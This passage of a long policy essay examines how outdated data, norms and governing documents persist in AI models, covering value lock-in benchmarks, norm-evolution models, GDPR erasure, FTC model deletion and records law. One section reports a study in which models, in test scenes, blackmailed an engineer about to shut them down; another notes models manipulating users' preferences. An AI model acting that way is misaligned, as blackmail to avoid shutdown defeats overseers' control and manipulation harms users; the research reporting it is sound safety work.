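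Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) respond to such cases in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*. They propose that whoever withdraws a dataset should assess the risks, plan how to limit the disruption, set a timetable, allow appeals and say what will happen to the data. Conferences and journals would check whether new papers rely on withdrawn datasets, and a central repository would record withdrawals and changes. The appeals process resembles Rapport's panel, but the repository addresses a problem he never had, because he did not need to tell thousands of strangers that their copy had been withdrawn.

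Even a well-publicised withdrawal can leave part of a dataset in use. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures, in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and images. CIFAR-10 stayed in use. It is a popular set of 60,000 pictures that researchers had selected from Tiny Images years earlier and labelled themselves. Keeping it in use may well be justified, since the selection left out most of the original. But people who rely on a subset can't tell whether a withdrawal covers it unless the notice lists the known subsets and gives a decision on each.

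## When learned norms become outdated

The sample retention schedule had no closing date for the assumption that a wife owes her husband obedience, because no register records when a norm, a shared standard for how people ought to behave, has ended. Parts of the change in attitudes to wives can be dated from English law, such as the 1882 act that let married women own property in their own right. But some people still think a wife should obey her husband. A developer could use a survey to count them, but still wouldn't know how few there must be before the norm has expired.

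People can settle a disagreement about who is prime minister by looking it up, but they may still disagree about a norm after they have settled every fact. A change in norms may also be a mistake, because a newer norm may only be more popular than the one it replaced, whereas a newer medical guideline usually rests on more evidence. In the 1920s, many American states passed laws allowing the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit, and many educated people saw this as progress. Updating a model to match their opinions would have made it worse.

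### Value lock-in

Value lock-in is the worry that widely used AI models will hold a society's values in place, including values it would otherwise have outgrown. A model learns values from its training text and from people who rate its answers. Millions of users then take advice from it, some adopt values from its answers, and what they write becomes training data for the next model. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that current training methods do little to prevent this, because the ratings reflect the raters' moral blind spots.

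There is decent evidence that AI models can change people's minds. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote alongside an opinionated model. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Neither experiment shows a model preventing people's values from changing. The conspiracy study suggests the opposite, since the model weakened beliefs that people held firmly. Lock-in would require models to push many users mostly towards older values for years, which short experiments can't test.

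### A benchmark built from nine centuries of text

Alignment methods train a model to behave as people want. Qiu and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well these methods work when what people want changes. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal texts and other documents dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they further trained two Llama 3 models on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of their time.

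To compare values, the researchers put 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews to a model and reduced its answers to 19 scores. Two models count as similar if their scores form a similar pattern. The benchmark then sets three tasks, each moving forward one century at a time:

- In Follow, the method sees the preferences of the current century's stand-in and has to match its values.
- In Predict, it sees the same information but earns more for matching the values of later centuries.
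- In Coevolve, the stand-in also trains on the AI's outputs, so the AI can speed up or hold back the values it is learning from. The score depends on how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

The simplest method, which the researchers call lifelong alignment, repeats ordinary alignment training in every century. Extrapolative methods try to project the trend in preferences and train on the projection. Suppose people in one century preferred answer A to answer B, which counts as +1, and people in the next preferred B, which counts as −1. Continuing that straight line for two more centuries gives

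$$3 \times (-1) - 2 \times (+1) = -5$$

The method therefore trains on a preference for B five times as strong as the observed one. When the preference is the same in two centuries, the projection leaves it unchanged.

The table gives each method's best score with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Higher scores are better, and scores in different columns aren't comparable.

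| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Extrapolative, first order | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extrapolative, second order | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Second-order extrapolation is the straight-line projection just described. It did worst at prediction, the task it was designed for, and best at Coevolve. If the paper's formula is taken literally, the first-order version assumes that preferences will stay as they are. That would make it the same as lifelong alignment, and the two have nearly identical scores here.

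Results were erratic with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to predict people's ratings. The same two methods scored 3.58 and 0.58 on Follow when each century's training built on the last. Qiu and colleagues say such drops usually mean the training broke the model's ability to follow instructions, and they call all their results exploratory.

They also compared continuing from the model aligned to the previous century with restarting each time from the original model, which had not been trained on the earlier centuries' preferences. If old norms lingered, continuing should have done worse. With DPO and lifelong alignment, it did slightly better on Follow, at 7.03 against 6.91. That is mildly reassuring, although an overall similarity score could easily miss one old norm that survived.

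The models are imperfect stand-ins because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, and training it further on medieval documents does not remove that influence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The text is also almost entirely in English, so the benchmark follows one culture's history.

More fundamentally, Predict and Coevolve reward values for coming later in history. The researchers call their approach value-neutral, but under these scores, whatever direction history took counts as progress. A method that projected American opinion forward from 1925 might have favoured more forced sterilisation, and stopping would have required a reason other than the trend.

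### A model of evolving norms

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a mathematical model of how personal AI assistants might affect a society's values. They simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant. Three things change over time, each represented by a list of 60 numbers: each person's values (V), the assistant's record of those values (M), and the values that would serve people best in current conditions (E).

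At every step, four forces act on a person's values. Small random changes stand for exploration, neighbours pull the person towards their average, experience pulls towards E, and the assistant pulls towards M. For a single person, leaving out the random changes and the neighbours, the rules are

$$\dot V = \alpha (M - V) + w_{\text{learn}} (E - V)$$

$$\dot M = \lambda (V - M)$$

The dots mean rates of change. The parameter α sets the strength of the assistant's influence, w_learn how quickly the person learns from experience, and λ how quickly the assistant updates its record. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but more or less concedes in a footnote that it measures influence.

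Because the record is an average of what the person valued in the past, the assistant always pulls backwards. If E moves at a steady speed, the person ends up following it at a constant delay, measured in steps:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda \, w_{\text{learn}}}$$

With the paper's default settings (α and λ at 0.1, w_learn at 0.05), the delay is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. Raising α to 0.5 increases the delay to 120 steps. Raising λ to 0.5 as well brings it back to 40, so an assistant that updates faster can offset a stronger pull.

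The term "lock-in" overstates the effect of a delay, because people's values still change as fast as the world around them. It also overstates the effect of a sudden change. The paper proves that the gap between a population and the new optimum always closes eventually. In one simulation, a population with α at 0.5 seemed stuck far from the new optimum when the run ended, 120 steps after the shock. The run probably stopped too early to show the recovery, because with the default settings for learning and updating, such a gap would take about 89 steps to halve, compared with 14 without an assistant.

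The model comes closer to real lock-in in two extensions. One lets E respond to people's values, as when laws and institutions change because opinion has changed. When people change slowly, institutions then also change slowly, which leaves people less to catch up with. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn, society changes at half the speed of outside change when there are no assistants, at a third with the default assistant, and at a seventh with α at 0.5.

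The other extension adds a fixed set of values, written by the developer, that constantly pulls on every assistant's record. The paper uses it to show how different communities could become more alike, but the same equations can also be applied to a moving E. If the fixed values pull on the record as strongly as the user does, and the other settings keep their defaults, people's values move at only half the speed of E. The result is then a growing gap rather than just a delay, and the gap grows for as long as the developer changes nothing. This extension most resembles a language model in long service, whose weights are also fixed.

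All these results depend on the researchers' assumptions, and none of the settings comes from measurements of people. The main theorem, that harm always increases with α, follows almost directly from defining α as a pull towards the past. An assistant that helped its user think through a new situation would appear in the equations as faster learning and could shorten the delay. Everyone in the simulation has an assistant, and people decide how much to use it by how well it matches their values, without checking whether those values still fit the world. People whose values are outdated therefore keep trusting an assistant that is equally outdated.

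The most important assumption is that E is always the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, for instance if a society is eroding human rights, and that their model can't distinguish harmful changes from good ones. If the change were harmful, the 40-step delay would be protective.

The paper's proposed remedy has the same gap. The assistant would influence its user less, and update its record faster, whenever the user's values were far from E, the values that suit the times. This requires knowing E, and a developer who knew E could easily decide which norms had expired. The paper suggests using indirect signals instead but does not identify any.

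### Should models follow changing values?

One argument for letting a model's values follow changing norms is that keeping them fixed is also a choice. A model that kept its 2026 values until 2046 would be taking a side in the moral arguments of those twenty years. Tomašev and colleagues add an argument about individuals, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. When a person's values change over her lifetime, a rational decision should give some weight to her past, present and future values. An assistant that learns only from her history considers only her past values. If she put her career first in her twenties and has just had a child, it may keep steering her towards jobs she no longer wants.

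Critics of letting a model's values follow public opinion can point to sterilisation laws, or to any period in which a society became crueller. Such a model would offer no resistance at those times, when resistance would be most useful. It is also open to manipulation by anyone who can change what people tell it. A government that controlled the press, or a campaign that flooded the model with ratings, could change its values without persuading anyone at the company that made it.

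The model might also manipulate its users. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by Micah Carroll and others on recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. A system rewarded for satisfying preferences has an incentive to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If the model's values also follow those of its users, they may follow changes that the model caused.

Some rules are useful because they stay the same when users' opinions change. If enough users came to think that a model should help a jealous husband track his wife's phone, a model that adopted their view would stop refusing at a time when more husbands were asking for this help.

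One response is to update the model slowly. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, describes methods that fit a model to current preferences while penalising departures from behaviour that developers previously approved. The larger the penalty, the more slowly the model changes. Slow updating makes it harder for a short campaign or a passing panic to change the model, and it gives people time to object. But it slows good and bad changes equally, and a harmful trend that lasts for decades would still influence the model.

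*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that scheduled updates reduce the problem of static values without removing it, because the model still aims at a fixed target between revisions. That is true, but someone worried about manipulation would count the fixed periods as an advantage, because they give outsiders a stable target to inspect.

A second proposal keeps a core of rules fixed and lets the details change. *Living constitutions* (2026) suggests marking each provision of a model's governing document as settled, contested or underdetermined, and recording the positions that the document did not adopt. A later reviewer could then see that a provision had been disputed from the start. The paper tested its process only in simulations, which varied the share of bad actors in the population and the share of committee seats held by the developer. It assumed that the developer was well-meaning,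 and left repeated training of a real model to future work.

Choosing which norms belong in the settled core is difficult. A committee of respectable men in 1850 would probably have included a wife's obedience. The safest candidates are rules that protect people's ability to change their minds, such as a rule against deceiving or manipulating users, because these remain useful however opinion changes. Rules about how husbands and wives should live belong among the details.

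The model can also describe past norms without endorsing them, which is the extended kind of demotion proposed in the opening section. Giving advice is harder because the model has to start from some norm. Tomašev and colleagues discuss one approach, "Overton pluralism", in which the model presents the range of reasonable views. If a woman asks whether to take a job in another city, the model could offer several ways of weighing her career against her marriage. Someone still has to decide whether the view that she needs her husband's permission falls within that range. Who should have that authority is discussed again in a later section.

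These proposals work best together. A small fixed core covers the case where society changes for the worse, slow and public revision handles most other cases, and description preserves what the revisions drop. Developers can't use any of them to determine whether a particular change is progress.

### When a developer replaces its own document

Norms that developers write themselves should be the easiest to retire, because they have an owner, a date and a newer version. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document for its model, states that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that an earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles, whereas the current one relies more on judgement in each situation. This raises the question of whether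 an old document stops influencing the model once a new one replaces it.

Anthropic's own revisions are a weak test of whether a model still follows outdated norms. Zac and Drake note in *Claude's new constitution* that the January 2026 version contains almost everything in its predecessor, an internal text known as the "soul document", and is more than twice as long. A model that still followed the predecessor would mostly be following the new version too, so only a provision that Anthropic had reversed could show which one it was following.

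An old document can keep influencing models in the same ways as an outdated fact, through inherited weights, old web pages or training text that older models wrote. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 drafted ethical dilemmas, answered them, and rewrote its answers to fit the constitution. A habit from an earlier document could survive that process if the rewriting missed it.

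The same study gives the best available evidence on how such documents take effect. Its main tests placed models in fictional scenes where they could do something seriously wrong to further their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well. None of the stories was written to target blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

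Training on the reasons behind a norm also worked better than training on correct behaviour alone. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenes in which the AI behaved properly, but bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, it fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked as well as the largest set of such scenes.

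Training that generalises well can also make a norm harder to retire, because it carries the norm into situations that nobody listed, and a developer who later drops the norm can't list them either. The researchers also think that Claude misbehaved mainly where its safety training had gaps, and that it then fell back on what it had learned in its first stage of training, including science fiction about hostile AIs. If they are right, an old norm could disappear from every situation that the new training covers and return in an unfamiliar one. The drop in blackmail from 65 to 19 percent is consistent with this, because the new stories weakened the old expectations without eliminating their apparent effects. However, some of the remaining blackmail may have other causes, and the researchers expect more training documents to reduce it further.

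A new document may also change what a model says about its values more than the values it acts on. After the training, models gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released to the public.

Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that it often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the blackmail results, which come from older models and a handful of test scenes, but it makes the effects of replacing a document harder to predict. If training on a new document changed behaviour only in narrow contexts, older norms would still influence behaviour elsewhere. But if training on the old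 document had generalised just as poorly, it would have had little influence in those other contexts to begin with.

No direct test of replacement appears to have been published. The closest is *Change-Provenant Supervision* (Salas, 2026), which studied small trained additions to the open model Qwen3-14B. One addition was trained on decisions made under an old policy, and another on decisions made under the amended policy. Their training examples conflicted in 32 cases, but when the prompt left out the policy, the two produced identical plans for all 80 test inputs.

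That result probably arose because the inputs didn't bring out what either model had learned. It does not mean that the old policy had faded, because the model trained on that policy had never seen the new one that would replace it. Salas concludes only that similar behaviour can't show which policy a model learned from, and recommends checking every retained training example against the current policy.

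A proper test would need a provision in an old document that a new document reverses. It would also need three otherwise identical models, one trained on the old document, one on the new, and one on the old and then the new. If the third model behaved like the one trained only on the new document, the old document would no longer be influencing it. The comparison should include unfamiliar situations as well as direct questions about the provision, since a model might recite the new rule correctly and still act on the old one when nothing in the prompt points to the rule.

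## Deletion duties for personal data in models

Data protection law covers information about identifiable people. That includes the conversation a user deleted and the statement that a former prime minister holds office. It does not include the assumption that a wife owes her husband obedience or a replaced treatment guideline, because neither is about a particular person. The European Union's GDPR gives the user and the former prime minister rights that work much like expiry rules. Whether they can use those rights against a trained model depends largely on whether its weights contain personal data.

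### Storage limitation, accuracy and erasure

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose for the data requires. After that it must delete the data or make it anonymous. The article sets no fixed period, so each organisation has to choose one and be able to defend it. Choosing a period is manageable for a stored chat but harder for a general-purpose model, because a developer can describe the purpose as running and improving a chatbot, which has no obvious end. The US National Archives warns agencies against similarly open-ended closing dates.

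Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A model that names the former prime minister as the current one gets a fact about her wrong. Demotion would correct the error, since she did once hold the office. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2503310269*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that the principle suits language models badly because they produce probable text and sometimes make things up. That is a fair objection to an absolute standard, but the article requires only steps that are reasonable given the purpose of the processing. Developers can often take such a step for outdated facts, for example by having the model search the web before it names an office-holder.

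Article 17 lets people demand erasure if the organisation no longer needs the data, if they withdraw the consent it relied on, if they successfully object to the processing, or if the processing was unlawful, among other cases. The organisation then has to act without undue delay. However, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a company trained on a user's chat with her permission, her right to erasure from the model therefore depends on whether the company is still processing her data when it stores or runs the weights.

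Article 5, reproduced in Open Casebook's *AI Regulation*, lets an organisation store personal data for longer if it does so only for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, and with safeguards. The organisation may refuse an erasure request if erasing the data would seriously impair such work, or if it needs the data for a legal claim or for freedom of expression and information. For example, a former prime minister could not use Article 17 to remove her term of office from history books. These exceptions protect what the archivist Schellenberg called secondary value.

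The exceptions may not cover everything developers do with old models. For example, Anthropic still offers the retired Claude Opus 3 to paying subscribers. If that model's weights contain personal data, the company could perhaps defend storing them as research, but it would need a different justification for offering the model to subscribers.

### Whether weights contain personal data

Some argue that a model contains no personal data because its weights hold no separate records, so deletion duties end with the training set. Others argue that the weights are just an unusual way of storing the data. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority referred the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and noted that those authorities had no common position.

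The EDPB answered that December. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities have to examine each case. It accepts that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate. But information can concern a person even in encoded form, and details from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. Researchers have recovered some such details, including the addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2 mentioned earlier.

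A model can't be anonymous if its developer designed it to give out personal data from its training, as with one trained on a person's recordings to imitate her voice. Any other model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data went into it:

- Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains the data by asking the model questions, whether deliberately or by accident.

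Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the weights. They also have to consider the time and money an attacker would need and the technology available. The developer has to supply the evidence.

Taken literally, the second condition prevents almost every general chatbot from counting as anonymous. A model that can name a former prime minister outputs personal data from its training set whenever a user asks about her. The EDPB does not draw this conclusion about chatbots in general, but its examples of models that can't be anonymous include any model designed to use personal data from its training to answer questions about a specific person.

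The answer for a given model can also change. A model that nobody can extract data from in 2026 might fail the test in 2030 if attacks improve. A developer that had published the weights by then could not recall the copies.

The test is whether someone can recover the data, not whether the data influenced the model. Suppose a thousand users describe how they broke bad news to a relative, and a model learns from them to give gentler advice. If nobody can recover anything about any of these people, the GDPR does not cover that influence, even though a model trained without their conversations would give different advice. Making a model anonymous therefore achieves less than erasure. Filtering the model's answers is not enough to make it anonymous, though, because someone who has the weights can bypass the filter.

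A model may fail the test because it outputs facts about politicians, even if nobody could recover anything from the chat that the user deleted. Article 17 covers only data about the person making the request, so she would probably need some evidence that the model contains hers, and the developer is in a much better position to look for it. Article 11 may also help the developer, because it suspends the right to erasure if an organisation can show that it cannot identify the person in its data, unless she supplies details that allow it to do so.

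### Models built on unlawfully processed data

The EDPB also considers what happens when a developer had no right to use the data in the first place. For example, a company might train a medical chatbot on posts from a patients' forum without any legal basis. The board distinguishes three scenarios:

- The weights still contain personal data, and the same company runs the chatbot. Authorities decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes running it unlawful too. If the company relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that weighs its interests against those of the people affected, the earlier violation counts against it.
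- The weights still contain personal data, but a different organisation, such as a chain of clinics, runs the chatbot. The clinics should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a violation. The greater the risk to the patients, the more thorough the check should be.
- The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, so the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The developer has to prove that the model is anonymous, and authorities can still act against the training itself.

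The clinics' duty would be hard to fulfil for the many published models that have no documented parent, because a company could build on one without learning that an authority had acted against an earlier model it came from. The third scenario gives developers a good reason to protect the patients' privacy. It also lets a developer keep using whatever its model learned from the posts, as long as nobody can recover the posts.

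When an authority finds a violation, it can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. It can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it. Any such order has to be proportionate. The authority may consider the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the violation, the amount of personal data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

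Elsewhere in the opinion, the EDPB describes output filters and methods that try to remove personal data after training as extra safeguards that can help a developer justify relying on legitimate interest. It does not say that they would satisfy an erasure request. Its three scenarios cover only training that was unlawful from the start, so they offer limited guidance on a chat that a company used with permission and the user later deleted.

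### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. The member states would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so their position would not change whether model weights count as personal data.

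A proposed Article 88bis would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI with personal data, without asking for consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many companies already do so on disputed legal grounds. People would keep their right to object. noyb's *AI*, a statement by a European privacy group, criticises the article for putting AI companies' profits ahead of people's rights and argues that its safeguards repeat existing duties. The change matters for expiry because people can withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason, whereas an objection has to rest on the person's own situation, and the company can reject it if it has compelling grounds.

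A separate rule would cover sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in training data by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Article 17 has no such fallback for ordinary personal data. The Commission's original proposal was looser and allowed companies to suppress sensitive data in this way whenever removing it would take disproportionate effort. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that there is little practical guidance on how to erase sensitive data from a trained model. Until there is, companies will probably suppress it by default. Suppression would not work for published weights, because everyone who downloads the model receives whatever data it contains.

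CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report, recommends that the duty to avoid, remove or protect sensitive data should last for a system's whole life. A company that discovered patients' records two years after training would then have to remove or protect them, even if it had already finished checking the dataset.

The member states also want to clarify the status of pseudonymised data, in which codes typically replace names. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A developer that bought pseudonymised chats from another company might therefore be able to train on them without having to erase anyone's data later.

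### Model deletion in the United States

In the United States, model deletion began as a remedy for misconduct, and it applies whether or not anyone can recover the data from a model's weights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. According to *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), the order required the company to delete any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from that data.

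In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, which had developed facial recognition with customers' pictures. The settlement required the company to delete the models as well as the pictures. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* explains that if the company could go on using the models, it would keep what it had gained from the improper use. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, gave the same reason for requiring companies in general to delete such models.

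The FTC later extended model deletion to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, in a December 2023 case about allegedly discriminatory use of AI. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* argues that there are now two remedies, one for harm done in creating a model and one for harm done by using it. Only the first concerns training influence.

The FTC's settlement with the dating site OkCupid does not require anyone to delete photos or models, although the case seemed an obvious one for deletion. In 2014 OkCupid gave Clarifai, an AI company, nearly three million user photos along with location and other data, contrary to its own privacy policy. Clarifai had asked for the photos to train facial recognition, and OkCupid's founders were among Clarifai's investors. The FTC filed the settlement, which also covers OkCupid's affiliate Match Group Americas, on 30 March 2026. The *Stipulated Order for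 Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the two companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use and delete personal data. It imposes no payment, because the FTC has no power to issue penalties for violations of this kind. Clarifai was not a party to the case. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that many earlier privacy orders were stricter, with duties to run a compliance programme or notify the people affected.

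On the same day, FTC commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of the "more extreme measures", according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). He added that all options remained available but that a remedy has to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford also point to a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy that required no deletion.

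These comments fit a broader change in policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In December 2025 the commission set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, though that order concerned fake reviews, not deletion. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) predicts that the agency will tailor its remedies to actual consumer harm. The prediction comes from Kelley Drye, the law firm that represented Match, but it is consistent with Meador's remarks. The FTC has not renounced model deletion and may well use it again in a bad enough case.

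Clarifai deleted the photos even though the settlement did not require it. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had trained or how long they had been in use. If Clarifai trained the first models soon after it received the photos and kept those models until the deletion, the photos' influence lasted more than eleven years. The public has only the company's word that the models are gone, because the certification to the FTC covered only the data.

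### Whether deleting a whole model is proportionate

Wilf-Townsend calls the wording of the FTC's orders a "no bad bytes" rule. A company that trained a model on a billion files and obtained one of them unlawfully would have to destroy the model, regardless of whether that file had contributed anything, whether the company had known about the problem, or how valuable the model was. This makes the wording broader than disgorgement, to which supporters often compare model deletion. In disgorgement, a court makes a wrongdoer give up only the gains that the wrongdoing caused.

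He does not think the FTC has misused the remedy, since deletion was plausibly reasonable in its cases so far. He worries about private lawsuits. Someone with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset, and the company might pay far more than the claim was worth rather than risk losing it. No court had ruled on model deletion when he wrote. He wants judges to weigh how culpable the company was, how much deletion would burden the company and third parties, what harm the model would otherwise do, and whether a milder remedy would be enough.

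Supporters reply that a company that deletes only the data still has a working model, and that companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. These are good reasons to have the remedy available, but they don't address the objection about the single file.

The difficulty of proof is a better reason to be wary of a strict causation test. Usually only the developer could afford to train a second model without the unlawful data and compare the two. If the injured person had to prove the contribution, the difficulty of measuring influence would benefit the wrongdoer. Assessing files one at a time would also be misleading, because files that hardly matter alone can matter together. A court could address both problems by assessing all the unlawful data as a group and requiring the developer to show that the data contributed little.

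On that approach, deletion would probably have been proportionate for Clarifai, because three million faces is a lot of material for a facial recognition model and nobody in the photos had agreed to this use. Destroying a model that millions of people use because of one deleted chat would be clearly disproportionate. A deadline for replacing it with a model trained without the chat, like the twelve months in the sample schedule, would be much better. The EDPB's approach is close to what Wilf-Townsend proposes, since European authorities must consider proportionality and can order the whole model erased only where erasing part of the dataset isn't possible.

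### What companies promise about deleted chats

The United States has no general federal right to erasure. In states without their own privacy laws, what a user can expect after deleting a chat depends mainly on the company's promises.

Anthropic and OpenAI promise to delete their stored copies of a chat, normally within about 30 days after the user deletes it, unless a court order or one of the longer retention periods described earlier applies.

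The companies say much less about models that have already learned from a chat. Anthropic states that the data remains in finished models. OpenAI's claim that its models retain no copies of their training data is less accurate, because it implies that the models contain nothing to delete. Neither statement gives a date by which a deleted chat will stop influencing the models people use.

In Europe, a company can't remove a user's rights under Article 17 of the GDPR by disclosing in advance that finished models will keep the user's data. If the weights contain that data, the user can demand erasure unless an exception applies. In the United States, the same disclosure protects the company. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, described the OkCupid case as enforcing the privacy promises that companies make. A company could face a similar case if it promised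 to remove every trace of a deleted chat but kept running a model trained on it. A company that tells users their chats will stay in finished models has made no such promise, so American law gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible about models they have already trained.

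## Who has the authority to decide

An American company that makes no promise about its trained models can decide largely alone whether a deleted chat still influences them. US federal agencies can't decide alone to destroy their own records, because the law divides that decision among several parties. Two lawsuits show how this division can fail.

### How federal law divides the decision

An agency that wants to destroy a type of record submits a schedule with a proposed retention period to the National Archives. An appraiser reviews the proposal, may ask to see examples, and reports on whether the records have lasting value. If the schedule is the first to cover those records, or shortens an existing retention period, the National Archives must publish a notice. The public then has 45 days to comment, and the National Archives posts a reply. The Archivist of the United States, who heads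 the National Archives, makes the final decision. The process can take more than a year for a complex schedule. The National Archives can later withdraw its approval if destroying the records would harm the government's interests or individual rights.

People who object can sue. Judges review whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious" rather than choosing which records to keep themselves. A decision can fail this test if officials ignored something the law required them to consider, such as the records' value for research.

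### The FBI files case

In 1946 the National Archives allowed the FBI to destroy the closed files of its field offices, mistakenly believing that headquarters had the same information. The field offices usually kept the surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' own words, and sent headquarters only summaries. Judge Harold Greene found in *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster* (1980) that no archivist looked at any FBI files over the next thirty years. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director until 1972, did not let outsiders see them.

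In February 1975 a stronger Freedom of Information Act took effect, giving the public a way to request FBI files. Within two months the FBI asked for permission to destroy certain field-office files, and the National Archives promptly agreed. *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (Steinwall, 1986) cites testimony that about 710,000 cubic feet of field-office material disappeared between October 1976 and September 1978. The historian John Rosenberg asked the office in Mobile, Alabama, for its files on a civil rights lawyer. The office had destroyed them at about the time he asked, according to the American Historical Association (1980), and the FBI blamed human error.

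Under public pressure, archivists finally compared 76 FBI field-office files with the matching headquarters files in 1978, but FBI staff picked the files. The archivists again concluded that field-office files weren't worth keeping permanently.

Historians, journalists and people the FBI had investigated sued in June 1979. On 10 January 1980, Greene stopped the FBI from destroying files until the two agencies produced a proper plan, which he wanted within 90 days. He did not find that the FBI was hiding misconduct. He thought officials more likely wanted to avoid the work of answering requests, which was also not a lawful reason to destroy records. When the government complained about the cost of storage, he answered that Congress had already put review ahead of cost. He refused the plaintiffs' request to appoint someone to supervise the files.

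A year later the government had made no real progress, so Greene held a hearing and then set detailed deadlines. The National Archives formed a 17-person task force, which sampled 16,750 case files at headquarters, seven field offices and two offices abroad. The task force also asked scholars to name exceptional cases that should be kept regardless of what happened to the rest. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* describes this as the most elaborate and expensive appraisal in the institution's history. The agencies submitted their plan in November 1981.

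The government also appealed. Wald, Ginsburg and Van Pelt (1983), in *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. William H. Webster*, confirmed that private citizens could challenge such decisions and that the two agencies had failed in their duties over the schedules of 1975 and 1976. They observed that agencies have a "built-in incentive to dispose of records relating to 'mistakes'". But they also limited Greene's ruling, holding that the law permits but does not require archivists to inspect files before approving their destruction, and that Greene could not order them to inspect tax returns, grand jury materials or electronic surveillance records.

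Greene accepted the final plan on 9 September 1986. That met his condition for lifting the ban, more than six and a half years after he had imposed it.

Steinwall points out that the archivists had generally followed their profession's accepted practice of relying on an agency's description of its own records. A regulator who approved a developer's plan based on the developer's summary of its training data would repeat their mistake. An outside reviewer of AI models would need the right to inspect a sample that the developer had not chosen.

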